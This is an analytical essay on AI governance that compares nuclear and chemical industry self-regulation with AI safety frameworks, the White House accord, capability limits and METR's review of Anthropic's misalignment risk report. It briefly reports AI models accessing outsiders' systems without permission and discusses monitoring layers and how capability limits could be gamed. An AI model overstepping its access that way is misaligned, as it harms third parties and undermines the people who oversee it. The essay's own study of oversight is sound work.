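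Writers disagree about why INPO worked. The engineer Jack Devanney credits the operators' financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, operators in effect insure one another, so all of them may have to pay for a bad accident at one plant. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney thinks a plant without it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. He has a low opinion of inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and a much higher one of INPO's, who had run plants themselves and knew where to look for problems.

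*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives more weight to the regulator, the NRC, which Rees had called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

A threat like this can work even if inspectors rarely use it. Suppose a plant can save $10 million by putting off a repair, and its managers would pay $4 million to avoid embarrassment in front of other operators. Peer pressure alone won't get the repair done. But if there is also a one in ten chance that the inspectors will go to the regulator and cause a $100 million shutdown, the expected cost of delay rises to $14 million and the plant makes the repair.

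The two explanations are compatible, and both involve the state, since Congress passed the law that made operators liable for one another. It is hard to say how much INPO achieved by itself. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes industry bodies and federal agencies tightening safety at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find each plant's faults. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still work closely together, and jointly prepared the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

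### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the industry's main trade association therefore made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care, with ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

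The codes specified practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody else had to check the report, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which stops competitors from acting together against the public's interest, also limited the penalties the association could impose.

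King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions records from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that emitted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis.

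The evidence that Responsible Care made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at first, which would have made them look dirtier. But none of the tests showed that membership helped. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to real progress that had little to do with the programme.

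King and Lenox suggest that careless companies could use membership to look the same as careful ones. They also point out that members were protecting their shared reputation, whereas fishers who limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on. A trade association can improve a reputation through publicity without making anything safer. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have adopted environmental codes in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy. The public now regards AI developers in a similar way.

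The chemical association later replaced the original codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King looks back on this research, concludes that effective programmes have impartial checks, a forum for changing the rules, and pressure from regulators or campaigners.

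INPO's inspectors had the knowledge to find problems and the NRC had the power to act on them, while Responsible Care at first had neither. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the regulator's effect alone, especially since there were fewer nuclear operators and government regulation limited competition between them. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs usually kept its customers, whereas an AI developer that stopped to fix a problem might lose them to a less careful rival.

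### Six arrangements for AI

The table compares the main arrangements for AI as they stood in early December 2026. The last two are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | Who checks | What a breach costs | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer writes its own | Mostly the developer, sometimes with invited reviewers | Reputation, and fines under some laws | Varies by company |
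| Frontier Model Forum | Large American developers | No outside body | Other members' trust | None made public |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its launch | Members test models together | No penalty | Meetings, but no fixed cycle |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Auditors hired by each company | Reputation | Deadlines in December and January, then "regular" meetings |
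| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not settled | Tied to capability, not dates |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Independent checkers, not yet named | Not settled | None yet, though G20 leaders meet yearly |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will then add. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Each company chooses its own limits, so two companies can both keep this promise while accepting very different risks.

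A company may also make its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles the conditional cooperation that Ostrom found among villagers, but a company may have to guess what its rivals are doing, and one careless release could give several others an excuse to loosen their requirements.

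Some governments have backed these frameworks with law. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish one and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the European Union's AI Act, fines on makers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, a much larger penalty for a large company.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each has a reason to do this because an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's. A company has much less reason to tell its rivals that it skipped a test. The members exchange this information in confidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they share.

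The network of government AI institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. The institutes can't order companies to do anything, but they develop common ways of testing models, which could eventually give governments something like the neighbours' count of cows in Törbel. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a US framework that the White House reviewed with four companies in August 2026. Under it, developers can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before its release, but they can also decline.

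### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the accord's main architect, according to Semafor and Politico reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

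*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the process. The accord also covers models that break into other systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed outsiders' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed accidents of their own.

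The accord initially had no deadlines. In early December, a White House task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on some with the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

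The auditors are an improvement on the original Responsible Care, in which companies graded themselves. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, who have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired in December may also start work before the company has set the standards to audit against. Like the chemical codes, the accord mostly requires people and procedures and sets no limit on risk, so a company could meet every deadline and still run a dangerous test.

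Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AI firms therefore face a weaker threat of regulation than the one INPO's inspectors could rely on, though the accord allows that its measures might one day become law.

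Presidents can also abandon one another's arrangements. In 2023, 15 American companies made voluntary AI commitments to President Joe Biden, and Apple joined them the following year, according to the White House (2024). Biden's executive order on AI built on those commitments, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. The six companies have agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, but the meetings have no fixed dates, so they depend on the companies and the president staying interested.

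### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on AI capability that are much closer to a village's limit on cows. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company, argues that developers should keep building more capable AI but limit how far it surpasses people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

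To enforce a limit, developers need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing it partly on perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

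perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity. Developers would have to test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models divide text into pieces.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more data. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a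 model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on text prediction and still build a more dangerous model, much as a household in Törbel could keep to its allowed number of cows but buy bigger ones. Using several measures together would make the limit harder to game, but it would also give developers more to argue about.

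The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a reasonable complaint about a limit that has no number and can rise. But it is too dismissive of the exchange that followed, because two leading rivals have now discussed a common measure in public and one has published its figures.

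Britain made a broader proposal on the same day. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes China, so it could bring American and Chinese leaders into the same agreement, which none of the American arrangements can do. But it works by consensus and cannot punish members, and its presidency passes to another country each year.

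### What METR could see at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most informative example of outside checking so far, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

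METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's conclusion could therefore become wrong simply because its models improved, and METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

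In November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated this acceleration.

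Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders could now compare the company's judgement with METR's, though the timing doesn't show that METR caused the decision.

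Anthropic left some examples that METR had seen out of the public version of its risk report. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the study of acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

The second reason is plausible, since the race models give some support for hiding information that would show rivals how far ahead a company is or help them catch up. But the redaction also stops the public from checking METR's reasoning. INPO's inspectors dealt with a similar problem by keeping their assessments private while remaining free to report a bad one to the NRC. METR can publish its doubts, but it can't take them to a regulator with the power to halt a training run.

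No law requires Anthropic to give METR this kind of access. A company that lets reviewers in risks public criticism, while a more secretive rival may appear safer because nobody has looked. Responsible Care had a related flaw, since outsiders could not tell its careful members from the careless ones. If every frontier developer had to accept a comparable review, allowing one would no longer put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

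### Chinese developers and the dispute over copying

All six signatories of the White House accord are American. Several of the strongest developers outside it are Chinese, and some of them release their models' weights. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

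Moonshot, a developer outside the accord, gave up some capability to reduce misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But the previous model scored only 33%, so the new one is still far better at hacking, and anyone who downloads it can try to train the missing skills back in.

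American officials complain that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July 2026.

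The American companies describe a boundary problem like one an alpine village might face, where outsiders use what members have paid for without accepting the members' rules. Copying a model's answers does not use them up, but it can spread a danger, because a developer that copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards.

Whether American companies could slow the frontier by themselves also depends on how much distillation matters. An American pause would slow Chinese developers too if they rely heavily on copying American models, since they would have less to copy, but it would let them catch up if they could make the same progress alone. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Those who blame distillation for China's progress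 therefore have less reason to argue that China would overtake the United States if American companies paused.

The American and Chinese governments have different interests in distillation. American companies want to stop others from using it to copy their models, while Chinese companies want to keep using it, as many developers do. A safety agreement that also banned distillation would require China to accept a commercial loss in exchange for a shared benefit. Negotiators might get further by discussing safety and distillation separately, beginning with accidents that neither country wants.

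### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to check code found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Programmers had to respond to this shared hazard within days. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the response. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, but word of the flaws had already leaked.

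Publishing a fix creates common knowledge that helps both defenders and attackers. Website owners all learn at the same moment that they need to act, but attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In Hirano, the temple bell let every household start at the same time. Here, defenders had to update many separate websites, and an attacker could exploit any one that had not yet been updated.

The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attacks. The quick response may have helped, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on ordinary websites than people had feared. A few days without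 mass attacks is too short a period to tell which explanation is right.

The site owners didn't need the threat of fines to act, because each was protecting its own site as well as its visitors. Similarly, in the Balinese game, when pests are bad enough, farmers need only agree on a date. The weak point was secrecy before the fix was ready, because one person could gain attention or money by leaking the news while everyone else bore the risk.

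Governments have started to support this work. A US executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in which companies can voluntarily help find and fix software flaws (CGTN, 2026). Access to the best tools is still uneven. When the order came out, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks, although it had just added 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). Volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs may need such a model as much as banks do.

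### How much depends on the state

The PHP response was the most decentralised of these cases. Researchers, volunteers and site owners, whose interests largely aligned, did most of the work without anyone in overall charge. The Frontier Model Forum also runs without a government, but it mainly covers information its members already have reasons to share.

Governments play a larger part where companies would have to give up an advantage. The White House announced the accord's deadlines and leads its meetings, and Britain wants to bring other states into an agreement. Developers may also need permission to cooperate, because rivals that agreed to hold back their products could break antitrust law, even if their purpose was safety. Ostrom's principle that governments should recognise the right to organise applies almost literally here.

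So far, governments have done more to bring companies together than to enforce the companies' agreements. The accord has no penalties, the American testing framework is optional, and nobody has to act on METR's findings. These arrangements therefore look more like Responsible Care with outside auditors than like INPO. The main exceptions are California's and Europe's laws, which cover only part of what the companies have promised.

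Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Letting auditors report serious problems to an agency with the power to stop a test or a release could be fairly inexpensive, and it would give companies a strong reason to fix those problems first. INPO's record suggests that the agency would not have to step in often.
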